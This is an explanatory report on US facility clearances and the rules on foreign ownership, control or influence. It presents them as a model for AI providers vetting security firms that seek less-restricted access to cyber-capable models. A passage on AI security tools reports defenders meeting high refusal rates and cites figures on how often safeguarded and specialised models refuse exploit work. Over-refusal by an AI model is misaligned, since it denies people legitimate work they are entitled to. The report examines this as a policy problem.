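# Facility clearances and foreign ownership mitigation as a model for vetting AI customer firms

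## What is a facility clearance, and why compare it with access to AI security tools?

A facility clearance is the US government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. A firm that builds military aircraft or writes software for an intelligence agency needs one before the government will share secrets with it. The clearance concerns the firm itself, including its senior officers, record and owners, and is in addition to background checks on individual employees.

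AI companies now face a similar decision. Some of their models can find and exploit software flaws, and the companies block ordinary users from much of that work. When a security firm asks for fewer restrictions, the AI company has to decide whether to trust the organisation, including employees and owners it will never meet. The US government has made such decisions about its contractors for decades, so its system is an obvious place to look for methods.

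### Classified information

Information becomes classified when the government designates it as needing protection against unauthorised disclosure, for the sake of national security. Only officials with written authority may make that designation in the first instance. The rulebook for companies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), has three levels, which differ in the harm that a leak could reasonably do:

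- Confidential: damage to national security
- Secret: serious damage
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage

At every level, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Some material, such as data on nuclear weapons and information about intelligence sources, carries further restrictions, and separate authorities decide who may see it.

Private companies hold much of this information because they make the equipment. Michael Thomas, director of the government's Information Security Oversight Office, gave an old example to an advisory committee, according to the National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026). Emerson Radio, better known for household radios, had a contract to make the proximity fuse, a device that sets off a warhead near its target without a direct hit. Julius Rosenberg, an inspector for the US Signal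 Corps, stole the technology and passed it to his Soviet handler. Investigating Emerson's shareholders would not have stopped him, because he had a legitimate reason to be near the fuse. Other leaks could start with the shareholders, and investigating the inspector would not prevent those.

### Clearing a person and clearing a company

The government therefore runs two kinds of check. A personnel clearance is a finding that the government can safely let a person see classified information up to a certain level. A facility clearance, formally called an entity eligibility determination, is the equivalent finding about an organisation.

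Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor may give an employee classified information only if the company's facility clearance reaches that level and the government has found the employee eligible at that level. The employee must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and must need the information for the work, a condition called need-to-know. So an engineer with a Top Secret personnel clearance, working for a firm with a Secret facility clearance, can see nothing above Secret in that job. A colleague with the same clearance who works on a different project may have no right to see the engineer's documents.

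The company check covers matters that no employee's file would contain, such as who owns the shares, who can appoint the directors and who has lent the firm money.

The word "facility" is misleading because it suggests a building. *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which the non-profit MITRE Corporation produced under a government contract, found that newcomers confuse the clearance with the separate process of building secure rooms and getting them approved. One company that already had a favourable finding from an intelligence organisation went through the Defense Department's whole process unnecessarily because it did not recognise the department's term for the same thing. MITRE wants the government to say "entity clearance" instead.

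A facility clearance does not by itself authorise a company to store classified material, and many cleared companies store none. Their employees read it at government sites or on other contractors' premises. Officials said about 8,000 facilities work this way, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). These companies most closely resemble AI customers, whose staff typically use a model that stays on the provider's computers. In both cases, the check is on whether the organisation is fit to have access, which the security of its own premises does little to establish.

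### The National Industrial Security Program

Facility clearances are part of the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which governs how private companies handle classified information. President George H. W. Bush created the programme on January 6, 1993, with *Executive Order 12829*. Various federal agencies had until then run their own industrial security programmes, and the order called for a "single, integrated, cohesive" one to replace them. It required contractors to protect classified information with safeguards equivalent to the government's own. Bush also intended the programme to preserve the country's economic and technological interests, and the order treats redundant or unnecessary requirements as an obstacle to that.

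The National Security Council gives the programme overall policy direction. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, writes directives that bind the agencies and monitors how they carry them out. The Secretary of Defense issues the operating manual and inspects contractors for the Defense Department (called the Department of War in some recent official documents) and other agencies. Under the office's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018), five agencies have their own security responsibilities within the programme: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security.

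Most companies deal only with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which is part of the Defense Department. DCSA serves that department and 35 other government agencies, which together account for an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts, according to GAO. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems in industry. The number of separate companies is smaller, because a large contractor may have many facilities.

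### Foreign ownership, control or influence

In 2023 DCSA identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information and technology from industry. GAO lists cyberattacks, insiders and exploited business relationships among the threats. Foreign actors may also be able to gain access by buying a company, which can be legal.

The government's term for this problem is foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A US company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters in its management or operations in a way that could give someone unauthorised access to classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "foreign interest" broadly to include foreign governments, businesses organised under foreign law, and any person who is not a US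 citizen or national.

Suppose a Belgian engineering group buys 60 percent of an Ohio firm that makes parts for missile guidance. The group can now elect most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive, cut the security budget or move the guidance work to an office that Belgian colleagues regularly visit. The test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is what the owner could do. The firm is therefore under FOCI even though nobody has done any of these things, every engineer in Ohio still has a valid personnel clearance, and Belgium is an ally.

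That finding need not end the firm's classified work. The government's stated policy is to allow foreign investment where national security permits, because it helps keep US industry healthy. An applicant under FOCI is ineligible for a clearance until measures that satisfy the government are in place. A company that already has a clearance may keep it while negotiating such measures in good faith, as long as no classified information appears to be at risk.

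### Privileged access to AI security tools

Computer security work is dual-use, meaning the same skills and tools serve defence and attack. A tester who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous will often write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An intruder wants the same code. Both may send an AI model identical requests, and the model has little information beyond what the user has typed.

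AI providers respond by limiting what everyone can do and then relaxing the limits for users they have vetted. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described stronger safeguards for all users and a pilot of wider access for trusted defenders. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards can also block legitimate defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

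Privileged AI security access is permission to use a model for security work that the provider refuses or limits for ordinary users. Its value depends on the model, but OpenAI's own figures from August 2026 give an idea. In an internal test, OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login check or developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model with the usual safeguards, completed 1.5 percent of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers only to approved applicants, completed 95 percent. The test did not measure whether any harm followed, but a gap that large makes the decision to approve an applicant very important.

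OpenAI's researchers also used the specialised model to find flaws in real software. They found two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and showed that an attacker could combine them to break out of one of V8's protective barriers. They reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. They also found more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder higher privileges in the kernel of a popular operating system, the core that controls everything else. Defenders can use such a list to write patches, but a criminal group or a hostile intelligence service could use it to break into systems, at least until the patches arrived.

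Many of the applicants are organisations. By April 2026 OpenAI was extending access to thousands of verified individuals and to hundreds of teams that defend critical software (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Staff in such a team share one approval. Access can also extend beyond the applicant's own staff and systems. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partner firms that use OpenAI's controlled models in work for other organisations. OpenAI asks applicants for identification and a professional use case, but states on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

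### What a check on a firm has to establish

A provider that vets an organisation needs to know whether the firm is what it says it is, and whether someone with influence over it could use the access for other purposes.

To answer the identity question, the provider has to confirm that the business exists, does security work, and has permission to test the systems it plans to test. OpenAI, for example, intends its access for work on systems that the user owns, operates or is explicitly authorised to examine. A gang that has registered a company and put up a plausible website may fail this check if the provider phones the clients it claims to have.

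Control is harder to see from outside. A consultancy could have thirty capable security testers, real clients and a clean record, yet be majority-owned by an investment fund acting for a hostile government. The fund can appoint a new managing director, demand copies of the consultancy's findings or put its own people on the account. Identity checks on the testers would find nothing, because none of them has done anything wrong. The consultancy is in much the same position as the Ohio parts maker, except that its owner could gain the use of a powerful tool rather than classified documents.

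The comparison is based on this resemblance and is an analogy to be tested. No law requires AI customers to hold a facility clearance. The NISP rule in the Code of Federal Regulations applies to organisations that receive access to classified information, and a commercial AI model is not classified merely because it is good at finding software flaws. A security firm also could not obtain a clearance just to reassure its AI provider, because a company cannot apply for its own. A provider that borrowed from the system would do so by choice and through its contracts, without the government's investigators or legal powers.

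An AI provider can also monitor how a customer uses a model and switch off access, whereas nobody can take a secret back from a person who has learned it. The provider still cannot take back knowledge of flaws the customer has already found. The NISP exists to protect one country's secrets, so it can sensibly treat every other country as foreign, but an AI provider with customers in Germany or Japan would first have to decide whose ownership counts as a danger, and to whom.

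## How does a company obtain and keep a facility clearance?

### Finding a sponsor

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it needs a sponsor, which can be a government contracting activity (an office with authority to buy for its agency) or a contractor that already has a clearance. The company must need classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one. A sponsor can act before the company wins a contract, as soon as the company would have to see classified information to take part, which may be while firms are still preparing their bids.

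Marlow Gate, an invented company, employs 40 people in Baltimore and tests computer networks for banks and hospitals. A large defence contractor wants its help in finding weaknesses in a military supply system, and the list of known weaknesses is classified Secret. The contractor has a clearance, so it can sponsor Marlow Gate for one at the Secret level. The rule forbids a company to use its clearance in advertising, so Marlow Gate could not use its own to win business from banks, although a job advertisement may mention that the post requires a personnel clearance.

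The sponsor answers for the need. DCSA decides whether Marlow Gate is fit to have the access.

### The application

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email. The company then has 20 days to provide its documents and forms, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for new businesses. The documents depend on how the business is organised and include the SF 328, on which a company discloses its foreign ties. The senior people who need personnel clearances have until day 45 to submit their own applications, according to DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025).

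DCSA issued *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) to stop incomplete packages from going back and forth. A company now gets one chance to correct a returned package, as Capeloto explained in *DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures* (2023).

According to a DCSA briefing for small businesses (2024), staff then sort the packages into two tiers. About 80 percent go into a simpler tier, and the other 20 percent go into a tier for companies that are complex or show signs of risk. Staff research each company and the threats to it, and decide what measures would reduce the risk. A DCSA representative holds an orientation meeting with the company, and the company puts any measures in place before DCSA makes its decision.

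### The conditions

To get a clearance, and to keep it, a company must meet these conditions:

- It needs classified information for a legitimate government requirement, and giving it access is consistent with national security.
- It exists under the law of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, an organised US territory or a federally acknowledged tribe.
- It is located in the United States or its territories.
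- It has a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings.
- Its three required officers are eligible for access to classified information, and the government has not barred them from its contracts.
- It is not under FOCI to such a degree that a clearance would conflict with the national interest.
- It has enough cleared employees to run its security programme.
- It does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

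It must also meet any further requirements in law or from the agency responsible for the information.

DCSA can check some of these requirements against public records. Marlow Gate is a Maryland corporation with an office in Baltimore, so it meets the requirements for where a company is organised and located. A company incorporated and based in Toronto would meet neither, even if all its owners and employees were American.

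Other conditions depend heavily on the agency's judgment. The agency decides what counts as an unacceptable risk, so it can refuse a company that has passed every formal test. This flexibility is useful against an adversary who knows the rules, but it also makes the outcome harder for an honest applicant to predict.

None of the conditions concerns the quality of the company's work. If Marlow Gate's testers are incompetent, the sponsor has to deal with it.

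### The three required officers

Every cleared company must have a senior management official, a facility security officer and an insider threat official. All three must be US citizens except in exceptional circumstances. The government investigates each of them and must find them eligible at the level of the company's clearance.

The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations. This person appoints the other two in writing, must stay fully informed about the classified work, and cannot delegate accountability for it. At Marlow Gate it is the chief executive, who would prefer to leave security to someone else. The rule is meant to prevent that, because a security officer without senior management's support can do little about a manager who ignores the rules to meet a deadline.

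The facility security officer supervises the daily security measures, such as recording who has access and making sure staff complete their training. The insider threat official runs a programme to spot employees who might misuse their access, which combines information from different departments. For example, a personnel manager may know that an employee is facing dismissal, while the computer staff know that the same employee has been copying an unusual number of files.

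A small company does not need three people for these jobs. The facility security officer may also be the insider threat official, as long as they have the authority to manage the programme (DCSA, 2026). Marlow Gate gives both jobs to its operations director.

### Other people with influence

The three officers are part of a larger group called key management personnel. The group also includes anyone who holds a majority interest in the company or has direct or indirect authority to influence its management or its classified work. The company lists these people, and DCSA has to agree with the list.

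DCSA can require each of them to obtain a personnel clearance, or it can let the company formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the governing board passes a resolution that the person does not need access, will not have it and can be effectively kept from it. The board must also declare that the person's position would not allow them to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A company can also exclude someone only from information above their clearance level, so a director with a Secret clearance can stay on the board of a company with a Top Secret clearance.

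A retired co-founder owns 30 percent of Marlow Gate and still sits on its board. The co-founder has no interest in the military project and does not want investigators examining their private finances. The chief executive owns the other 70 percent and can outvote the co-founder, so the board has a reasonable case for excluding the co-founder. Its case would be much weaker if the shareholdings were reversed. The board might still keep its promise to withhold documents, but the declaration about the co-founder's influence would be hard to believe.

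The board's resolution is worded differently when it covers a replacement who is waiting for a clearance. The board can temporarily exclude a new chief executive, as long as an employee with the right clearance takes over the security duties. This resolution omits the declaration about influence, because the board could not plausibly make it about the person running the company. A new facility security officer or insider threat official cannot start while waiting for a clearance, because a cleared employee must always hold those posts.

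### Interim, limited and final clearances

DCSA may, at its sole discretion, grant an interim clearance while the full investigations continue. It can withdraw the clearance if the company fails to cooperate with the rest of the process. With an interim Secret clearance, Marlow Gate could start work before investigators had finished investigating its chief executive and operations director.

An interim Secret clearance would not give Marlow Gate access to Secret information that is nuclear weapons data, NATO information, or material used to secure government communications. The clearance would also depend on a few people. If investigators found something troubling about the operations director and the government withdrew that person's temporary eligibility, the director could not appeal, and Marlow Gate would have to remove the director from the post or lose its interim clearance.

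A limited clearance covers one narrowly defined contract or circumstance, and only the classified information of the agency that asked for it. Only a government contracting activity can sponsor one. If a Navy office urgently needed a specialist firm for a single analysis, it would have to describe the compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited, and formally accept the risk. DCSA would confirm the clearance only to that office, so the firm could not use it to get classified work from the Army. The limits apply to all the firm's employees, whatever their citizenship, and the clearance ends when the need for it ends. A separate kind of limited clearance exists for some companies under foreign influence.

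A final clearance follows the full investigation and lasts until the government terminates or revokes it. Other security agencies in the NISP should accept it without repeating the investigation.

### Parents, partners and subcontractors

DCSA examines a parent company and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, the parent's must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. The standard exclusion resolution can cover an organisation as well as a person, so a subsidiary can use it to exclude a parent that has no need for the classified information. Some groups plan for this from the start by creating a subsidiary that does only government work, as Cooley GO describes. A company with several cleared sites must clear its headquarters to the highest level that any of them holds.

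A joint venture can have a clearance only if it is a legal entity, such as a limited liability company. If Marlow Gate and a radar manufacturer only signed a contract to work together, DCSA would have no organisation to clear. If they formed a new entity, it would need its own sponsor or classified contract, and its own security officers.

A prime contractor must hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractor's, even when only the subcontractor will see classified information. If Marlow Gate hired a laboratory to help with the supply system, it would in turn have a prime contractor's duties towards the laboratory. A freelance consultant counts as an employee of the hiring firm for security purposes, and can see classified information only on that firm's premises or during authorised visits elsewhere. DCSA decides when a self-employed consultant should also go through the company clearance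 process.

Universities also need facility clearances for classified work (DCSA, *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*). At a March 2026 meeting of the programme's advisory committee, an industry speaker argued that universities operate differently from businesses and should not have to go through a copy of the commercial process (Information Security Oversight Office, *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report*, 2026).

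### Permission to store classified material

A company that wants to store classified documents needs a second approval in addition to its facility clearance. It must have a government requirement to store them, and DCSA must approve its means of protecting them, such as safes, vaults and alarms. The approvals are separate because the clearance is based on the company's owners, officers and record, which don't show whether it can store documents securely. The separation also saves many companies from paying for a vault they don't need.

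Marlow Gate's testers read the list of weaknesses at the defence contractor's site, so the company does not ask for approval to store it. If the company later wanted to analyse the list on its own computers, it would need approval for the computers as well as for storage. It would also have to appoint an information system security manager with the technical skill to protect the computers.

Marlow Gate picks eight testers for the project, and the government can investigate them for personnel clearances while it is still examining the company. Marlow Gate cannot request clearances for all 40 employees just in case they are useful later, because the rule forbids companies from building a reserve of cleared workers.

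### What the company must report

A final clearance has no end date, so the government relies heavily on the company to report changes. The company must report a change of ownership, including share transfers that affect control. It must also report changes to its name, address, or key management personnel, and an approaching bankruptcy.

A company must tell DCSA in writing when it enters discussions that may reasonably lead to foreign ownership or control, so the government can object before the deal closes. If a Canadian firm offered to buy 60 percent of Marlow Gate, Marlow Gate would have to identify the buyer when negotiations began and propose a plan for limiting the buyer's influence.

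Companies find some of the deadlines difficult. At the March 2026 meeting, the industry speaker asked DCSA to relax its 30-day window for reporting significant foreign-ownership changes. She proposed letting companies notify their DCSA representative by email first and take longer to compile the details.

A company must also report adverse information about cleared employees, though not rumour, and this duty continues after the employee leaves. Suppose a stranger on a professional networking site offers one of Marlow Gate's testers a generous fee for a "market report" on military logistics. The company should report the approach if it suggests that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting the tester, even if the tester declined the offer. The company must report possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI and send a copy to DCSA.

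A company that suspects it has lost classified information or exposed it to the wrong person must begin an inquiry immediately. Once the inquiry confirms a loss, compromise or suspected compromise, the company sends DCSA an initial report, followed by a final report when the investigation ends. The final report names the people mainly responsible and describes any disciplinary action.

Contractors also have to report on each other. Marlow Gate's sponsor must tell DCSA if it learns that Marlow Gate may be unable to protect classified information, and Marlow Gate has the same duty towards its sponsor. A small subcontractor may hesitate to report the company that provides half its income, so Marlow Gate's duty is probably weaker in practice.

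The arrangement depends heavily on companies' honesty. A company that conceals a change of ownership breaks the rules, but DCSA may not find out until a review uncovers the change or someone else notices it.

### Security reviews and ratings

The company must inspect itself at least once a year. It writes a report on its findings and what it did about them, and keeps the report until DCSA has completed its next review. Each year, the senior management official certifies to DCSA that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results and that the company has corrected its problems. At Marlow Gate, the operations director appointed by the chief executive did most of the work, but the chief executive must sign the certification personally.

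DCSA also conducts its own reviews, and a company that refuses to take part cannot keep its clearance. The rule sets no fixed interval between reviews, and DCSA can hold them more or less often depending on the risk. The Defense Department told GAO in August 2026 that it planned to update the timelines in its manual. DCSA usually gives notice but can arrive unannounced. Reviewers can question employees and examine any area or container under the company's control, although they should avoid needless intrusion into personal belongings.

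DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process* describes a review as collaborative, with an emphasis on solving problems. DCSA staff check whether the company follows the operating manual and has fixed earlier faults. They also discuss how an adversary might try to reach classified information through that particular company, and whether the company has measures to prevent that.

Because Marlow Gate has no safes to examine, DCSA spends the company's first review on people and records. The reviewers ask the testers what they would do if a stranger offered them money for information, and ask the chief executive about threats to the supply-system project. They also find that a tester who resigned in the spring is still listed as having access. The operations director corrects the entry and changes the procedure for departing employees to prevent a repeat.

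DCSA then gives the facility one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. It considers how well the company follows the manual, how much management supports security, how aware the staff are, and the company's part in the wider security community. It looks at compliance first, and a company in "general conformity", meaning that the review found no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no serious security issues, receives at least a satisfactory rating. DCSA puts 99 percent of facilities in this group. One outdated entry that caused no harm is unlikely to count as systemic, so Marlow Gate can expect to be among them. The same error for a dozen former employees could count as systemic.

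### Losing a clearance

DCSA can invalidate a company's clearance, which suspends its eligibility to bid for or receive new classified contracts. The company can continue with existing ones if the government contracting activity agrees, so an agency does not have to abandon an unfinished project.

If the Canadian firm bought its 60 percent and Marlow Gate refused to negotiate limits on the new owner's power, DCSA would invalidate the clearance and notify Marlow Gate's government customers. DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, addressed its *Notification of Facility Clearance Invalidation for Yoh Services, LLC* to the heads of six federal organisations that sponsored the Philadelphia company through prime contractors. They included the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Energy Department.

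Revocation is more serious and ends the clearance. The government can revoke a clearance when a company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information or comply with the rules, and must revoke it when no security measure can remove the danger from a foreign owner.

A company can also lose its clearance without doing anything wrong. When Marlow Gate finishes its work on the supply system and has no other need for classified information, DCSA can terminate the clearance administratively after consulting the agencies concerned. The company can also request this itself, perhaps to avoid the annual inspections. After either a termination or a revocation, a company must return all the classified material it holds or dispose of it as DCSA instructs, though Marlow Gate never stored any.

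## How does the government decide that a company is under foreign influence?

DCSA looks for foreign people or organisations that could steer a company, then judges how much danger they pose to classified work. No fixed percentage of foreign shares puts a company under FOCI. Much of DCSA's information comes from the company's own answers on the SF 328, a form about foreign ties.

### The legal test

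Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign interest's power over a company matters only if it could expose classified information or harm classified work. A foreign landlord who decides when to repaint Marlow Gate's lobby has a little power over its operations, but could not use it to do either.

The power can be direct or indirect, and it may come from shares, a contract, or the ability to influence the appointment of a single director. Unused power counts too, as with the Ohio parts maker's Belgian owner. The directive that binds the agencies, in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, covers an interest that "is not currently exercising the power, but could". DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* goes further and includes power "whether or not exercisable". That would seem to cover an investor whose right to buy a majority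 of the shares begins in three years.

One line of the operating manual refers to a "foreign government" exercising the power, while the directive refers to a "foreign interest". On its own, that line would exclude private foreign owners, but DCSA uses the broader wording.

A test based on an owner's conduct would often come too late, because an owner who meant to steal secrets could do nothing wrong until the company had some worth stealing. A test based on an owner's power over the company also covers investors who have no interest in the classified work, so DCSA has to separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones.

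### The eight factors

To do that, DCSA considers eight factors together:

- any record of espionage against US targets, whether government or commercial
- any record of enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without authorisation
- its record of complying with US laws, regulations and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information it would see
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign influence, including whether foreign interests have a majority or a minority stake, at every level of parent company
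- any relevant security and information-sharing agreements between governments
- whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of the company, directly or indirectly
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence it

The rule does not assign weights to the factors. DCSA uses the same factors to decide whether the company is under FOCI, whether it can have access, and what protective measures it would need.

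Some of the factors concern the foreign country more than the company. Suppose two US firms each have a foreign shareholder with 30 percent of the votes and a seat on the board. One shareholder is a family business from a country that has a security agreement with the United States. The other is owned by a government whose spies have repeatedly stolen US military designs. The two shareholders have identical legal rights, but DCSA could reach very different conclusions about them.

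A company therefore cannot calculate the result in advance. It can dispute a finding, and DCSA must tell it how to appeal.

### The questions on the SF 328

A company completes the SF 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), during the clearance process and again when its answers change significantly. The form has nine yes-or-no questions about "foreign persons", a term that covers foreign nationals, governments and businesses, and any organisation that one of them controls or could control.

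| Question | The company must answer yes if | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | foreign persons own its shares or have committed capital to it, directly or indirectly | 5 percent of any class of shares, or of total capital commitment |
| 2 | it owns part of a foreign business, directly or through subsidiaries or affiliates | 10 percent |
| 3 | a foreign person sits on its governing body or holds a management position | none |
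| 4 | a foreign person could control its choice of directors or managers, or any of its decisions | none |
| 5 | it has contracts, understandings, grants, side letters or other arrangements with foreign persons | none |
| 6 | it has debts or other obligations to foreign persons, including as a guarantor | none |
| 7 | it received revenue, net income, tuition, gifts or endowments from foreign persons in its last fiscal year | 5 percent from one foreign person, or 15 percent from all of them |
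| 8 | its managers hold positions with foreign persons, or act as their consultants or representatives | none |
| 9 | other information suggests that a foreign person could influence it in a way that endangers government information or contracts | none |

The percentages determine what a company has to disclose, not whether it is under FOCI. When a company answers yes, DCSA judges how significant the answer is, what risk it creates and what, if anything, the company must do about it. Many yes answers may require no action, especially on Question 5, because few companies have no foreign suppliers or customers.

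Each yes answer also requires supporting documents. For Question 1, the company must provide a chart of every organisation above it and a list of its owners with each owner's share of the votes and of the capital. If a trust is involved, the company must name the beneficiaries, the trustees and whoever set up the trust. Small holdings can add up, so if two investors from South Korea own 3 percent each, the company must identify both because together they own more than 5 percent.

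Some shares are registered in the name of a broker or other stand-in, which hides the beneficial owner, whoever holds the voting or investment power. If 5 percent or more of any class of a company's voting shares is registered this way, the company must identify each foreign institutional investor that holds at least 5 percent. It must also disclose whether any investor has tried, successfully or not, to influence its strategy or choice of managers.

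Listed companies may not be able to add up small holdings by country. They receive filings about large shareholders but do not usually collect the information they would need about smaller ones. A facility security officer with 30 years' experience raised this problem during public consultation on the form, according to OMB.report's *Responses to FRN Comments*. The government replied that companies must make reasonable efforts in good faith. That is fair to honest companies, but it makes a "no" from a large listed company weaker evidence than a "no" from a firm with two owners.

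### The 2025 revision

The government tightened the form on May 12, 2025. *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions. The threshold for total foreign revenue fell from 30 percent to 15 percent. The new form drops the separate question about shares in nominee names, which had a 10 percent threshold, and applies the 5 percent rule under Question 1 instead. Question 5 now includes grants and side letters (private agreements that add to or change a main contract).

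The revision also added a statement for managers who work with foreign organisations. If Marlow Gate's operations director advised a Swiss software firm, the director would have to state what share of their time the work took and how many times a year they visited the firm.

GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) dates the current edition of the form to February 2026. Jones reports in *FOCI and the SF-328* that this edition still has nine questions and the same percentages. The questions that the law firm Arnold & Porter quoted in *DoD Extends Foreign Ownership Control or Influence Disclosure Requirements* (2026) also match the 2025 wording.

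Industry's main complaint is about the question on foreign agreements. At a March 2026 meeting of the programme's advisory committee, Jane Dinkel, an industry member, asked DCSA to narrow it. She said that answering it took companies months of internal coordination, much of it about irrelevant commercial arrangements. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) list it as Question 11, but the form has only nine questions, and industry's slides from the same meeting list it as Question 5.

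The Defense Department estimates that the whole form takes an average of 100 minutes. Both figures could be right, because a small firm with no foreign ties can answer no to nine questions, while a manufacturer with offices in thirty countries has to ask every department about its contracts.

The instructions do not require a company to ask every customer and supplier whether they are foreign. If it has many foreign dealings that are unrelated to defence and bring in under 5 percent of its gross income, it can summarise them by country. But it still has to find those contracts, and it must name every foreign person that provides its computer services, recruiting, accounting or legal advice.

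The company must also name every supplier of foreign products and services that it uses in government work. The security officer pointed out that a company supporting US forces abroad would have to list every supplier, including its hotels and its water supplier. The government replied that the requirement covers only products and services used for classified or other government work. That limit does not help the company in the example, because it uses the hotels and water for government work.

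### Following a chain of owners

Suppose Marlow Gate's owners sell most of their shares. A Delaware investment fund buys 55 percent, a Danish software company buys 8 percent, and the chief executive keeps 37 percent. A Brazilian holding company owns 60 percent of the fund, and American investors own the rest. Assume for now that each share in the fund carries one vote.

One way to measure the Brazilian company's interest is to multiply the two stakes:

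0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, or 33 percent

This is a fair measure of its financial interest. If Marlow Gate paid out $1 million in dividends and the fund passed on everything it received, the Brazilian company would get $330,000.

But the Brazilian company has far more power than its 33 percent share suggests. It can outvote everyone else in the fund, so it decides how the fund casts its 55 percent of the votes in Marlow Gate. That lets it choose Marlow Gate's directors. The American investors' share of Marlow Gate works out at 22 percent, but they cannot direct any of those votes.

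The SF 328 follows control through each link in this way. It takes its definition of a foreign person from the rules of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of US businesses. Under those rules, as published by FindLaw, any entity that a foreign person controls, or could control, is also a foreign person. The fund is therefore a foreign person despite its Delaware address, and Marlow Gate must report the fund's whole 55 percent. Marlow Gate is a foreign person too, so another cleared company that hired it would have to answer yes to Question 5.

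Multiplication would also be easy to exploit. An investor could control a company through a chain of five 51 percent stakes, but its multiplied share would be 0.51⁵, or about 3.5 percent, which is below the 5 percent disclosure threshold. An AI provider that asked customers about their owners would have to tell them which method to use, or two honest firms with the same ownership structure could give very different answers.

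US law sometimes calculates indirect ownership by multiplying the stakes in a chain of companies. In an example from *Substantial interest*, a CFIUS rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign government owns 75 percent of one company, which owns 49 percent of a second, so the government's indirect interest in the second company is 36.75 percent. If the first company owned 51 percent of the second, the rule would treat that stake as 100 percent, and the government's interest would be 75 percent, about double.

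### When shares and control come apart

Many investment funds are partnerships, in which a large investor may have no power over decisions. *Control*, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations that defines control for the SF 328, gives an example. Two limited partners each own 49 percent of a fund, and a general partner owns 2 percent but makes all the important decisions. The general partner alone controls the fund. If the limited partners could veto major investments and choose who represented the fund on company boards, all three would have control.

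So if the Brazilian company were a purely passive partner, its 60 percent would not give it control of the fund or of Marlow Gate. If the general partner were Brazilian, the fund would be under foreign control even if all the money were American. DCSA would have to read the partnership agreement to tell who controls the fund.

The Danish company's 8 percent stake is above the disclosure threshold, so Marlow Gate must report it. If the Danish company has no board seat or special rights, it probably does not control Marlow Gate. It cannot outvote either of the other shareholders.

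Special rights can give a foreign investor control of a company even if its stake is small. Under the CFIUS rule, a foreign investor with 9 percent of a company and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives controls it. A foreign private equity fund with 7 percent and the right to terminate significant contracts also has control. An investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders.

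The FOCI test is broader than this definition of control. The investor with one seat in seven would not control the company, but its power to appoint a director could still be enough for a FOCI finding. So if the Danish company gained a seat on Marlow Gate's board, DCSA would have to consider what its director could do.

Separate investors can also control a company by acting together. In another of the rule's examples, five unrelated foreign investors each own 10 percent of a US company, and one American owns the other half. The five control the company if they financed their purchase jointly and vote as a block, but not if they have no formal or informal agreement, even though the shareholder list would be the same in both cases.

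### Debt, income and contracts

A company can have only American shareholders and still be under FOCI. Suppose Marlow Gate's original owners keep all their shares, and the company borrows $2 million from a New York bank. Because a foreign group owns the bank, Marlow Gate must answer yes to Question 6. The owners have pledged most of their shares as security, so if the company cannot repay the loan, the foreign group could end up owning it.

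The form would therefore require Marlow Gate to describe the collateral, the conditions of the loan and any right of the lender to take over its operations. If the lender could convert the debt into shares, Marlow Gate would have to state what percentage the lender would then own. It would also have to report its total assets and liabilities for three years, which would help DCSA judge how likely it was to default.

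A foreign customer can also have leverage through the income it provides. If Marlow Gate has $8 million in annual revenue and a foreign hospital chain pays it $600,000 of that, Marlow Gate must report the chain as a source of 7.5 percent of its revenue. The chain probably could not force any important decision, because Marlow Gate could survive without it. A customer that provided 60 percent of revenue could ask to put its own engineer in the office, and the chief executive might find it hard to refuse.

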